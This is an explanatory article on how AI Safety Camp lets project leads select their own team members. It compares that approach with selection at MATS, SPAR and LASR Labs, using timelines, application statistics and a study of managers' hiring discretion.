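# How AI Safety Camp lets project leads choose their own teams

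## How does a team get chosen at AI Safety Camp?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is an online, part-time programme in which small teams spend about three months on a project in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It now runs once a year, from January to April. Team members work about ten hours a week, often alongside a job or degree, and meet online every week. Some teams study the inner workings of language models, some write policy papers, and some campaign for a halt to AI development. Many participants are new to the field and want to find out whether it suits them. Stipends are available only when donors fund them, and the organisers had no money for stipends when they announced the 11th edition.

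The first camp took place in 2018. The first eight camps had a total of 251 participants. The ninth had 159, according to Linda Linsefors, who ran it with one colleague.

Applicants join AI Safety Camp by joining a specific project. The organisers, a staff of two or three, first assess the project plans and the people who would lead them, then decide which projects may recruit. Each project lead (a "research lead" in earlier editions), who proposed the project and will run it, decides which applicants join the team. This rule, lead selection for short, has clearly applied since the 9th edition.

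The 12th edition has just reached the stage where leads choose their teams. Team applications opened on 13 November 2026 and closed on 29 November, according to Larkin (2026) in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a directory of ways into the field. The window was six days shorter than the year before. If the camp keeps to its usual calendar, leads are interviewing in December. The 11th edition is the latest to have completed the whole cycle, so its calendar is the one to follow.

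### The 11th edition, step by step

| Date | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2025 | Deadline for applications to lead a project, with a draft proposal | Would-be leads |
| 19 October | Deadline for the refined proposal, after feedback and a call | Would-be leads, with organisers |
| 1 November | Publication of accepted projects; team applications open | Organisers |
| 23 November | Team applications close | Applicants |
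| 21 December | Deadline for choosing teams | Project leads |
| 10–11 January 2026 | Opening weekend | Everyone |
| 12 January – 19 April | Project work | Teams |
| 24–27 April (provisional) | Final presentations | Teams |

The organisers first planned to take team applications from 25 October to 16 November, according to *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*. On the homepage for the 11th edition, both dates were a week later. The leads' deadline of 21 December did not change, so they had four weeks instead of five to make their final choice after applications closed.

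A would-be lead needs some experience and an idea, which need not be original. For research projects, the organisers accept one year of a PhD, an internship at an AI safety organisation, or an earlier programme such as a previous camp or MATS, which places selected fellows with established researchers full-time. Other research experience can count too. For projects meant to stop harmful AI development, they want someone who has overseen that kind of work or has a solid plan to recruit teammates who have. A person may submit two proposals but lead only one project, and must work on it at least ten hours a week.

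The proposals then went through a round of editing. The organisers promised at least one individual call to everyone who applied on time. The organiser whose ideas were closest to the proposal worked on it with its author, mainly through comments in the document, and former leads and a few other trusted people could also comment. Only the revised version counted towards the decision. This process takes a lot of staff time, and Linsefors called individual feedback on proposals the biggest bottleneck in the camp's system.

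The final version of the proposal also goes on AI Safety Camp's website, so the organisers use the proposal template to tell would-be leads to write with a potential applicant in mind. The proposal includes a summary of 50 to 200 words, a longer plan with a fallback, a statement of what the team will have produced by the end, and a section on ways the project might make the world worse. The lead also states the team's size (normally three to five people, counting the lead), the skills every member must have, and the skills that would be welcome even if they are hard to find. The organisers read these criteria before applications open.

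### What the organisers judge

The organisers look first at the theory of change, which explains how the project would reduce risk from AI if it succeeded. They ask whether the plan is well thought out and whether a remote team could carry it out in three months; a very ambitious lead may have to choose a smaller goal within the plan. They also consider downside risk, most often the risk that the work speeds up AI capabilities, and reject projects they expect to advance capabilities more than safety. Finally, they assess the lead's skills, commitment and available time. Because they will advertise the project and help recruit for it, they want to know that the lead "will not let your team down".

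Linsefors explained, in the comments under AI Safety Camp's fundraiser for its 11th edition, that the organisers accept every project that meets a minimum standard, and that projects had not had to compete with each other because the format scales so easily. The organisers are strictest about projects that might do active harm. *Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024), the same appeal as posted on a discussion forum, adds that they may accept a proposal they do not yet consider a priority if its lead uses the feedback and puts in the time to guide teammates. For the 9th edition, the organisers rejected about a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and about a fifth of all the others, while working unpaid and with less time for vetting than they wanted.

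Whether projects will have to start competing for places depends partly on money. In the same appeal, the organisers offered to host 25 projects if they raised $40,000 and 35 if they raised $70,000. The 11th edition opened with 27 public projects. If there were more good proposals than the staff could support, the organisers would have to rank them instead of only applying a minimum standard.

Chris Leong, who led a 10th-edition project on wise AI advisers, praised the camp warmly in the fundraiser's comments but asked for somewhat more filtering. The organisers avoid judging which research directions are worth pursuing because they see participants as adults who can decide for themselves. Leong suspected that this expects too much of newcomers. Linsefors replied that every project already needs a theory of impact that makes sense. This does not fully address Leong's request, because he wanted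 a *strong* theory of impact from each project, and the organisers promise only a plausible one, "under some reasonable assumptions", on the 11th edition's homepage. They may since have moved slightly towards Leong's position. In its fundraiser for the 12th edition, AI Safety Camp said it intended to evaluate research assumptions more rigorously during the application process, but did not describe how.

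### What the leads decide

Once the projects were public in the 11th edition, applicants could apply to the particular projects that interested them or fill in one generic application for all of them. People may apply to any number of projects but may join only one team. In the comments under *AI Safety Camp 10*, the announcement of the 10th edition's projects, an organiser explained that the limit exists because people who had joined two teams in the past usually ran out of time and dropped out of one. Participants commit to at least ten hours a week on their project, but they may also help another team informally.

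Applicants for that edition read in the same comments that applying a day late would probably not hurt their chances much, but that sooner was better because many leads would start forming their teams right after the deadline.

Linsefors told prospective leads that they would pick out the promising applications, hold the interviews and make the final selection, while the organisers would supply structure and guidance. The calls for leads contain no mention of an organiser veto over individual choices or a common scoring scheme. Each lead sets the entry requirements for their project.

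The organisers have told leads they may apply two preferences beyond skill and fit. In *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, the call for leads for the 9th edition, Linda and Remmelt said that leads could favour people with more time to give. The minimum was then five hours a week, so applicants could differ widely in the time they offered; the camp has since gone back to ten. For the 10th edition, leads could apply to live for part or all of the camp at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, a residence with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Leads who did so could give priority to applicants able to join them there. The organisers warned that leads who selected for closeness to effective altruism might miss good applicants from the many other communities the camp welcomes.

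Two leads may want the same person. The organisers expected this, since they told applicants in *AI Safety Camp 2024*, the announcement of the 9th edition, that one or more leads might invite them to an interview. But the camp's published instructions contain no procedure for rival offers, such as a ranking of applicants, an order in which leads choose, or a rule about who gives way. The applicant probably decides, because nobody can make a volunteer join a team and the one-team rule forces a choice. This is an inference from the other rules, and leads may well settle some cases among themselves.

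Applicants also have at least a little influence. Roland Pihlakas entered the 10th edition with three projects and committed to running whichever attracted the most interest. Two other projects on that year's list, a white paper on pausing large AI training runs and a video campaign, had no lead when applications opened and could go ahead only if someone volunteered to lead them.

### How many applications reach a lead?

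Remmelt and colleagues reported that the 10th edition received 405 applications, up 65% on the year before, for 32 projects, up 19%. That is about 12.7 applications per project, or 13.5 excluding the two projects without leads.

The organisers did not say whether the 405 counts people or separate bids for particular projects, which affects how much a lead has to read. A rough check against the previous edition makes people (or forms, one per person) more likely. A rise of 65% to 405 implies about 245 applications for the 9th edition. That edition had 159 participants, and subtracting one lead for each of the 29 projects on its list leaves about 130 team members. If the 245 were separate bids and each applicant had made two, only about 122 people would have applied, fewer than got in. The check is not conclusive, because some members may have joined by another route.

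On that reading, each lead has more applications to read. If each of the 405 people applied to three projects, a number assumed only for illustration, there would be 1,215 applications, or about 38 for the average lead. A lead looking for four team members would take roughly one in ten. Generic applications would add to this. If forty people filled in the generic form and every lead saw them all, each lead would have forty more applications to read. These figures are averages, and a popular project might draw several times as many applicants as an obscure one.

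A lead accepts one in ten applications, but an applicant's chance of joining a team looks much better than that because one person can apply to several projects. At the template's normal team size, 32 projects have room for 64 to 128 members besides their leads. Teams in the 9th edition were larger, and at that size there would be about 145 places. Between one in six and a little over one in three of the 405 applicants would therefore have found a team. Larkin cites an estimate within that range, around 20%, for part-time remote programmes in general.

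### How the rule came about

At the first camp, participants formed their own teams. Some later editions admitted people before finding mentors, experienced researchers who would advise them. In both formats, people joined the camp before there was a lead who could choose them, so the organisers must have decided whom to admit.

By the 8th edition, from March to June 2023, the camp looked much as it does now from the outside. Applicants chose from 14 projects, each with a named lead. It is less clear who made the final decision on applicants. In *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*, the organisers promised that every applicant would hear by 1 March, and wrote of informing them of "our decision". That suggests central selection, in which programme staff decide who gets in, though the organisers could have consulted the leads or even just passed on the leads' choices. The organisers have also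 written that team applications used to take up more of their time than any other part of running the camp, which also suggests central selection.

The organisers made the change explicit in the 9th edition, which recruited in late 2023. They announced that leads would "directly review applications this round", with organisers helping only if a project received an overwhelming number. Leads had until 22 December to choose, and the organisers promised every applicant an answer by 28 December. They wrote to leads that a project was "totally in your hands", with the organisers "just there at the start". The 10th and 11th editions kept the arrangement. Leads in the 9th edition could still run two projects, though the organisers advised against it, but the limit has been one since the 10th.

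## Why do the organisers leave the choice to project leads?

The organisers explained the change in December 2023, while they were raising money for the 10th edition. They wrote that reviewers had often been unsure how to judge an applicant's fit for a project that required particular skills, whereas leads "usually have a clear sense" of whom they would want to work with for three months. They also said that team applications had been taking up staff time. The organisers now help leads prepare interview questions specific to each project.

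The organisers' stated reasons for letting leads choose their teams are therefore team fit and staff time. A month later, in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) warned that they would not run a 10th edition without funding. In the comments, Linsefors defended the camp's design much more fully, mostly its reliance on little-known leads and its light filtering of projects. Those arguments bear only indirectly on who chooses team members.

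### What a lead knows about fit

The projects in the 9th edition ranged from agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) to copyright litigation. An organiser who chose every team would have to recognise promising applicants in each of these fields.

Marcel Mir, for example, joined that edition just after a master's degree in technology law. The team was building a simple technical tool to help developers meet a transparency requirement in the EU's AI Act, and Mir adapted it to European copyright and data protection law. In a comment under AI Safety Camp's fundraiser for the 11th edition, Mir called the camp a gate into AI governance. A reviewer looking for general promise in AI safety might well have passed over a new law graduate. The lead of that project had an obvious use for one. (People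 who write under a fundraiser are mostly people for whom the camp went well, so this is only an illustration.)

The lead also knows which skills the team is missing. In its proposal template, AI Safety Camp asks leads which necessary skills they lack and must find in someone else. An applicant's value depends on who else joins, because a second good programmer may add less than a first competent writer. Someone who scores applicants one at a time, without a particular team in mind, will miss this.

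The lead is also the person most affected by a poor choice of teammate. In the 9th edition, Linda and Remmelt told leads that they would do project work like everyone else on the team and choose a new direction when the plan failed. Each team also has a coordinator, who schedules meetings and checks on progress, but the lead can hold that role too. If a teammate who has agreed to schedule meetings doesn't do it, the lead must be ready to step in. The same mistake would barely affect an organiser with more than twenty teams to look after. This argument follows from the duties the organisers give leads, though they don't make it themselves.

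The organisers do not seem to have changed what they wanted in a team member. *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023* and the call for leads a year later list the same grounds for selecting team members: relevant skills, understanding and commitment to the project. Leads were already working members of their teams in the earlier edition, so the new rule moved the judgement to the team member with the most at stake.

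### Two organisers and 159 participants

The camp's staff shrank just as the camp grew. The organisers had frozen their salary money because it came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and creditors might claim it back. Their operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen ran the 9th edition as volunteers. Its 159 participants were a record, as Linsefors noted. Thomas Kwa, a critic in the January 2024 discussion, counted 52 participants in the edition before. (The organisers' own figure that January was 130 participants in 26 projects. The later total may include the leads, since 130 and 26 make 156.)

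The number of projects grew from 14 in the 8th edition to 29 in the 9th, so two people would have had to match applications to twice as many sets of requirements. The number of applicants did not force the change, because it stayed roughly the same. The organisers counted 219 team applications for the 8th edition and 222 for the 9th, though the second count dates from December 2023 and the final number was probably a little higher.

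The timetable also became shorter. In the 8th edition, the last applicants could wait 41 days after the deadline for an answer, until three days before the camp began, though most heard sooner. In the 9th, leads had to choose their teams within 21 days of the deadline. The earlier timetable may simply have been looser, but it is hard to see how two volunteers could have interviewed applicants for 29 projects in December. If each of the 222 applicants had a half-hour interview, a length assumed for illustration, the interviews alone would take 111 hours, or about four hours for each of 29 leads.

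Letting leads choose their teams also leaves staff more time for work that only they can do. Linsefors said that feedback on proposals was already the bottleneck, and she wrote in the January discussion that more staff could help leads make better projects. In a comment under AI Safety Camp's funding case for the 11th edition, an organiser said that communications and logistics take up more than half of their time. They added that a third organiser would have helped evaluate the technical proposals and run events, but did not mention choosing team members.

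The organisers present the format as one they prefer, and they kept it after donors began paying them again. But they have never had enough money for a full staff, so it is unclear what they would do with one. The cheapest version they proposed for the 10th edition had two people working for four months and no continuous support for teams during the projects. Remmelt and Linsefors described a minimal camp where they would get leads started over two and a half months and "leave the rest to them". Such a camp needs leads who can run a team alone, and it would be odd to let them do that for three months without letting them choose its members.

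### The bargain with leads

Kwa had suggested that AI Safety Camp might make poor use of experienced researchers' time, which MATS treats as scarce. Linsefors replied that the camp does not depend on those researchers. Leads bring a project and put in the hours "in exchange for extra hands on their projects", and the organisers help them find people. She said that leads had been very happy with this so far, though this is an organiser's report rather than a survey result.

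Letting leads choose their teams fits this bargain well, though Linsefors did not make the connection. If a lead's main reward is extra help, assigning them people they did not want would make that reward much smaller. Someone leading a project for a small stipend, or for nothing, has little reason to accept that, though a well-paid supervisor might.

The open call also gives the camp far more possible leads than a programme that relies on well-known mentors. Linsefors wrote that this brings in "research leads you've never heard of". Elsewhere on the forum, she said that the camp is not trying to attract high-profile leads, because they can find collaborators through MATS or by posting online. She wants to start collaborations that would not otherwise happen.

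Tristan Williams, a former project lead, seems to be the sort of lead she had in mind. In a comment on the fundraiser for the 11th edition, Williams said that leading a project at SPAR, another research programme that matches newcomers with project supervisors, would probably have required more experience. AI Safety Camp had judged the application largely on the idea. Two of Williams's team members later turned to AI safety, and at least one of them said the project was a significant part of the reason. Williams did not claim to know what would have happened without the camp.

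A larger pool of leads means less experienced leads. Linsefors herself asked how inexperienced people leading other inexperienced people could go well. She answered that leads are welcome to teach, but their main job is to propose, plan and run a project, which she considers much easier than general mentorship. Besides a written plan, the organisers require leads to take an active part in the work. Linsefors thinks this participation makes up "to a large extent" for their lack of experience, though she did not compare more and less active leads.

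That answer is more convincing as a reason to let leads run their projects than as a reason to let them choose their teams. Working with a team every week helps a lead notice that a plan is failing and change it, but by then the lead has already chosen the team.

### Ideas without curation

Linsefors thinks there is a significant chance that nobody has yet thought of the solution to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. She believes the only way to explore is to let people follow their own ideas and to "avoid top down curation". She is wary of trying to pick the projects that will succeed because she has started more research projects than she has finished and has changed her mind many times.

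Linsefors and Ellen also disagree about whether artificial general intelligence can be made safe. Ellen believes that nobody can do it, and so wants only projects that aim to stop AI progress. Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible but needs more time. For the 9th edition they divided the camp into two streams, and each could accept projects without the other's agreement. They would probably also have found it hard to agree on what the ideal participant looks like, and they don't have to when project leads choose their own teams. Ellen has also said that the camp does not select heavily for young people the organisers consider highly promising, and gave this as one reason it does not fit some funders' programmes.

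If the organisers don't curate projects, participants could waste time on bad ones. Linsefors replied that participants are adults who can judge a published plan for themselves, which Leong later questioned. One participant in the 8th edition regretted joining and would have learned more doing other things. Linsefors said she took that seriously, but weighed it against the many alumni who had told her how useful the camp was.

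Even if this argument is right, it supports only the applicant's freedom to choose a project, not the lead's power to choose among applicants. The lead can still reject an adult who has read the plan, judged it worthwhile and applied. The case for giving leads that power has to rest on fit, staff time and the bargain.

### How good are leads at choosing?

The fit argument holds only if a lead's clear sense of whom to work with is accurate. For research projects, the organisers ask leads for research experience, not hiring experience. A lead one year into a PhD may never have interviewed anyone.

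The best evidence is indirect and comes from a very different kind of hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry, test grading or call-centre work. The firms gradually introduced an online test that rated applicants green (high potential), yellow or red. Managers saw the scores but could still hire whomever they chose. The data covered nearly 266,000 hires. About 91,000 of these were made after the test was introduced, from 400,000 applicants handled by 445 managers.

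The economists measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed, since half the workers left within 99 days and the firms paid for weeks of training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%. The economists then looked at exceptions, where a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one.

A manager might overrule the test for good or bad reasons, and a simple model separates them. The manager's payoff from a hire is (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*, where *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that attracts the manager to that person, and *k*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the manager gives to *b*. A high *k* can mean favouritism or honest misjudgement. The manager sees *a* only through a noisy signal, such as an interview. Managers with unusually good information or a high *k* will make many exceptions.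 If good information were the whole explanation, managers who made more exceptions would make better hires.

Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires. With all controls included, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Hoffman and colleagues also compared red applicants hired as exceptions with applicants the same managers had passed over at first and hired in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer. The six firms with data on output per hour showed no sign that managers were trading longer stays for faster workers. The study was not an experiment, and it had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because better-scoring applicants turned the job down. The result held in several checks for this.

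These managers presumably had a clear sense of whom they wanted, too, which is a reason to be careful with the organisers' phrase. But the comparison with AI Safety Camp is loose. The workers each did a single measurable task and did not work in teams. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so getting on well with them mattered little. Hoffman and colleagues point out both limits and say a manager's private judgement may be more useful where the work is complex and skilled. They cite Li and Agha (2015), who found that human reviewers of scientific proposals picked up valuable information that CVs and other measures missed. The camp's participants are also volunteers in a three-month research team, not employees deciding whether to keep a job.

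A more basic difference is that AI Safety Camp has no tested score for a lead to overrule. If the organisers took the choice back, they would be replacing a lead's judgement of an application with a reviewer's, and they say the earlier reviewers were often unsure. The study is evidence for using good tests, but it is little evidence that central reviewers without one would choose better than leads.

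In the model's terms, a lead who must work with the team has less reason than a personnel manager to indulge a preference that harms the project. But a lead with a stake in the result may still make honest mistakes, such as taking shared interests for competence. Hoffman and colleagues mention a case study of elite professional firms in which shared leisure activities were among the most important influences on hiring.

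The lead's interests also differ from the camp's. Linsefors wants as many people as possible to have a chance to join the field, while the lead wants the project to succeed. The applicant who would help the project most may need the camp less than the other applicants do.

Leads also do not see the whole pool of applicants. Someone who ranks sixth for a popular project might be the best candidate for an obscure one, but its lead will not know unless that person also applied there or used the generic form. This mattered less in the 9th edition, when about half or more of the applicants got in and leads were mostly sorting people into teams. Since applications rose to 405 for the 10th, leads have been turning away many more people, and a misjudgement is more likely to keep someone out of the camp altogether.

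Leads also get little practice at choosing teams. The average manager in the hiring study chose from 18 separate pools of applicants, and many still overruled the test to their firm's detriment. The economists suggest, among other remedies, giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out. A lead at AI Safety Camp gets plenty of feedback within weeks, but can only use it to choose another team by returning for another edition.

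## How does this differ from selection at MATS?

MATS mentors also choose the people they will supervise, but MATS staff first test the applicants and reject most of them before any mentor reads an application. A matching process then settles the offers. AI Safety Camp has neither step. The camp also accepts any project lead whose plan meets its minimum standard, whereas MATS has far more would-be mentors than it can support.

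### From application to offer

The latest cohort to go through the process starts on 19 January 2027, and MATS opens applications for the next one on 17 December. MATS has seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, and policy and governance. Each track contains several streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda.

Applicants to MATS for Winter 2027 first applied to tracks, by 6 September. They described their background, wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words, took a 20-minute reasoning test and named two referees. In the empirical track, those who got through then took one or two standard tests of technical skill and research taste (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing). The coding test took three to five hours. Those who passed could then apply to individual streams. The other tracks had no such tests, and their applicants went straight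 on to the streams. MATS contacted referees for only some of the remaining applicants.

Mentors then joined the selection process. In October and early November, they read the applications to their own streams, often held interviews or set work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. Applicants also ranked the streams. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the matching process uses both sets of rankings to make a single offer to anyone several streams want.

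MATS's single-offer system is recent. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for Winter 2026, MATS said it had previously let applicants who succeeded with several mentors choose between them. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes how an applicant interviewed with twelve of the 40 mentors in 2024, got an unusually high five acceptances, and then took an opportunity elsewhere. Five mentors therefore lost a fellow they had picked, whereas only one would have under the current system. AI Safety Camp has no published procedure to protect its leads from this.

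### What the central screen does

MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort, the largest up to then. MATS says the general application took one or two hours. Later evaluations depended on the mentor and stream.

According to an unsigned working analysis of selection at MATS (May 2026), about 2,200 people applied, about 600 reached the mentors and about 120 received offers. The central stages therefore removed nearly three-quarters of the applicants, and the mentors chose about one in five of the rest.

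A language model did much of the central grading. For the empirical track, MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The analysis checked the score by comparing applicants whom at least one stream ranked with applicants whom no stream ranked. In a random pair with one applicant from each group, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 82% of the time. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because most low scorers never reached a mentor who could have ranked them. Among applicants who did reach mentors, the figure was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

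Some of the remaining disagreement arose because streams wanted different kinds of people. Interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to mathematics and relevant research. Control and oversight streams, which study how to keep untrusted AI systems in check, gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. This supports the camp organisers' view that a reviewer without a particular project in mind will struggle to judge fit. The mentors' descriptions on the Summer 2026 page differ just as much. An agent foundations mentor wanted "philosophical skill times mathematical skill", while Arthur Conmy, who leads an interpretability stream, wanted people who work fast, because Conmy finds it easier to steer a project than to teach speed.

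MATS has also had trouble finding a central test that would justify overruling a lead, like the one that beat managers' discretion in the hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues. For several cohorts, MATS used a standard coding test called CodeSignal. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that results on this test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. Only people who got in have ratings, which makes any relation look weaker than it is. Everything in the applications together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts, each with fewer than 60 fellows in the sample.

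### Two programmes moving in opposite directions

MATS used to work much more like the camp does now. For Winter 2024–25, MATS told candidates to apply to a particular mentor "who will independently review their application". It centralised part of the review for Winter 2026 and fully centralised the first review for Summer 2026. AI Safety Camp had made the opposite change in late 2023, when its organisers handed the applications to the project leads.

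The number of applicants probably had a lot to do with the change. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 878 completed applications for Winter 2024–25 and 2,210 for Summer 2026. MATS had already planned, in its retrospective on Winter 2023–24, to check more applicants' software engineering before mentors saw them. Neither programme describes the change this way, but each seems to have moved the reading of applications away from the people whose time was scarcest, who are the mentors at MATS and the two or three organisers at the camp.

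### Who gets to choose

For Winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors together asked for 223 scholars (now called fellows), but MATS expected to accept only 80. It asked twelve advisers from safety non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers to rate the prospective mentors, who received a median of four ratings each. MATS generally accepted mentors with an average of at least 7 out of 10, and added some with averages between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. It also used the ratings to help decide how many scholars each mentor could take.

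At MATS, staff choose advisers, who choose mentors, who choose scholars. MATS called this a "chain of trust". The staff wanted sound decisions in research areas where they were not experts. The camp's organisers have the same problem, but mostly deal with it by asking for a written project plan and helping its author improve it.

Mentors continued to compete after that. For Summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, and MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 57 mentors and 98 fellows.

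The bar for leading a project at AI Safety Camp is much lower than for mentoring at MATS. Finishing MATS is enough research experience to lead a camp project, so a person could be a MATS fellow in the summer and be choosing their own team by December. A MATS mentor supervises fellows who have their own projects and may meet them for only an hour a week, whereas a camp lead works alongside the team for at least ten hours a week.

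Pay differs even more than hours. When donors fund stipends, AI Safety Camp offers $1,000 to each team member and $1,500 to each lead, but only if they say the money would help their work.

| | AI Safety Camp | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Who vets the lead or mentor? | Organisers, against a minimum standard | Staff, using expert advisers' ratings (Winter 2024–25) |
| Who screens applicants first? | The project lead | MATS, through central evaluations |
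| Who decides who joins? | The project lead | Mentors and applicants rank each other; MATS sends one offer |
| Hours | At least 10 a week for about three months, online | Normally 40 a week for 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London |
| Pay | Often none; small stipends when donors fund them | $19,200, plus housing, travel and weekday meals |
| Experience expected of applicants | Set by each lead | No AI safety experience required; streams set their own requirements |

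MATS is harder to enter than the last row suggests. Anyone over 18 may apply, but only about one applicant in eighteen received an offer for Summer 2026.

### SPAR and LASR Labs

SPAR is much closer to the camp. It is remote and part-time, and SPAR tells mentors that they make all the decisions, from the application questions to whether they take anyone at all. According to an older SPAR page for mentors, staff can help screen applicants if needed. The mentors usually have more experience than the camp requires of its leads, with a research record like that of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS graduate. They can commit as little as two hours a week.

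When people apply to individual projects, as they do at SPAR, some projects get far more applications than others. In Fall 2025, the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. SPAR expected to accept over 200 mentees across more than 80 projects that round, or about two and a half per project. At that average, the most popular project would accept about 1% of its applicants and the least popular about half.

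Applying to more SPAR projects helps, but less than one might expect. Among people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 20% for three to five and 33% for six to ten. If every application had the same independent chance, and people typically applied to the middle number in their range, the 13% would imply a success rate of about 9% per application. Someone who applied to eight projects would then have about a 50% chance of a place. The gap may mean that mentors tend to reject the same people, or that people's later choices suit them less well.

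LASR Labs, a full-time programme in London, admits people first and forms teams afterwards. For its Winter 2027 round, it planned to send offers in November after a skills assessment and an interview. Participants spend the first week of the programme, in January, studying a handful of possible projects and then say which they prefer. LASR matches them into teams of three or four, each with a supervisor. LASR had not announced the supervisors when applications opened. A supervisor may have some influence, but nobody can pick applicants for a particular team months in advance, as a camp lead does.

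This gives participants time to compare projects before they commit to one, and LASR treats judging projects as a skill for them to learn. It probably works because LASR's projects are all technical and call for similar abilities. The camp would find it harder to admit 150 people before matching them to projects, because too few of them might be able to work on copyright litigation. One large MATS stream, whose mentors share an application, uses a version of the same design. Fellows there hear project pitches after they arrive, try some projects for about a week and then submit their preferences.

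### The people MATS misses

Commenting on Remmelt and Linsefors's January 2024 appeal, Kwa argued that MATS had become more prestigious than the camp. Strong newcomers could also join the Astra fellowship or go directly to residencies at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Kwa therefore expected the camp not to attract the best people.

Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average but said this was by design, because a lower bar lets in people whom MATS and other prestigious programmes miss. Some participants go on to MATS later, which she took as proof that the camp can support people whom MATS's selection does "not yet recognise". Kwa later acknowledged that she might be right about why the lower average was acceptable.

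The formula MATS used for Summer 2026 could lead it to miss some promising applicants. It multiplied the research score by 1 for experience directly relevant to the streams a person applied to, by 0.85 for adjacent experience and by 0.60 for distant experience. Suppose two applicants would each score 80 out of 100 on every part before this adjustment. The one with direct experience gets 80 overall, while the one from a distant field gets 0.50 × 48 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80 = 64. That penalty may be sensible for a twelve-week programme that wants people to start quickly, but it falls on the kind of newcomer the camp wants to reach, even though MATS also says it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook".

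Fourteen people who failed MATS's central stage in Summer 2026 were trainees of a mentor with a separate selection process. Streams ended up ranking eight of the fourteen, mostly through that process. So a mentor with other information wanted people whom the central screen had rejected. Nobody has shown that they went on to do better work than the people who passed.

The participants who later attend MATS are weaker evidence than Linsefors suggested. Some may never have applied to MATS before, perhaps because they couldn't leave a job for three months. Others may have been too inexperienced at first and learned what they needed at the camp, in which case MATS would have been right to reject them earlier. In the MATS data, returning applicants do better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them get past the early stages. But the analysis couldn't separate real improvement from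 the possibility that more promising people are more likely to reapply.

Linsefors's argument also concerns how high the bar is, rather than who sets it. Central staff could set a low bar, and a project lead with forty applications for four places can set a high one. The camp now turns away most of its applicants, so leads who simply pick the strongest CVs could miss many of the same people that MATS does.

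### Why the outcomes don't settle it

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. These figures don't isolate the effect of central screening, because both programmes also pay people to work full-time, in person, with experienced supervisors. A team member who worked the camp's minimum of ten hours a week for the 11th edition's fourteen weeks put in 140 hours, compared with 480 for a full-time MATS fellow. Many of the people MATS admits might also have found a job in the field anyway.

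The programmes also take people at different stages. Sam Holton, who led an outside assessment of the camp's impact, sees MATS as a next step after the camp for many participants. Holton therefore thinks you can't cleanly compare what each programme spends to produce a researcher. A camp alumnus who goes through MATS and then gets a safety job is a success for both.

The most useful comparison is between MATS cohorts, where pay and hours stayed much more alike while the selection process changed. Mentors' average ratings of their fellows were between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026, and did not visibly improve when the last of these used a partly central review. This is weak evidence that who reads applications first matters less than one might think. But mentors made the final choice in every cohort, so they were rating people they had picked themselves.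 Fully central first review began with the next cohort, which had no ratings yet when the analysis appeared.

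## How uneven are the results?

The evidence on AI Safety Camp consists of project descriptions, participants' comments, and one assessment that the organisers commissioned. MATS, by contrast, can compare its mentors' ratings from one cohort to the next. The camp's projects vary widely in entry requirements, leadership and output, but it is rarely clear whether the leads' choice of team members contributed to this variation.

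### Who can join what

On the project page for AI Safety Camp's 11th edition, project leads differed in how much they asked of applicants. Jobst Heitzig proposed a project on AI agents that gently increase human power instead of maximising a fixed goal. Every member needed solid Python skills and a solid understanding of Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step choices under uncertainty. Most also needed experience with deep learning. Kuil Schoneveld, who wanted to design new kinds of interfaces for AI, would take people interested in engineering, writing or design, or anyone "generally open-minded and quick to learn".

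About a third of the 27 projects asked for some Python, though even these differed in how much experience they required. Adrians Skapars, whose project tested simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity, said the work needed "almost no background knowledge" and that ChatGPT could probably write the harder code. Manuela García Toro welcomed entry-level researchers to a project on the psychological risks of chatbots.

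Most of these differences come from the work itself, and central selection would not remove them. Applicants can also see them in advance and apply elsewhere.

Jonathan Kallay's requirement is harder to defend. The project aimed to give consumers more leverage over AI companies. Because its goal was alignment with the values of most humans, Kallay wrote, "it is not open to rationalists, transhumanists, etc." Many people in AI safety are rationalists, a community centred on the forum LessWrong. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities.

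Other leads also asked about beliefs. One outreach project wanted people who think the public should help decide where AI development goes. The job meant writing to hundreds of people and organisations to win their support, which someone who disagreed would probably do badly. Kallay's rule instead excludes people by group, whatever they think of the project. A rationalist who shares its aim cannot join, and the "etc." makes it unclear who else is excluded.

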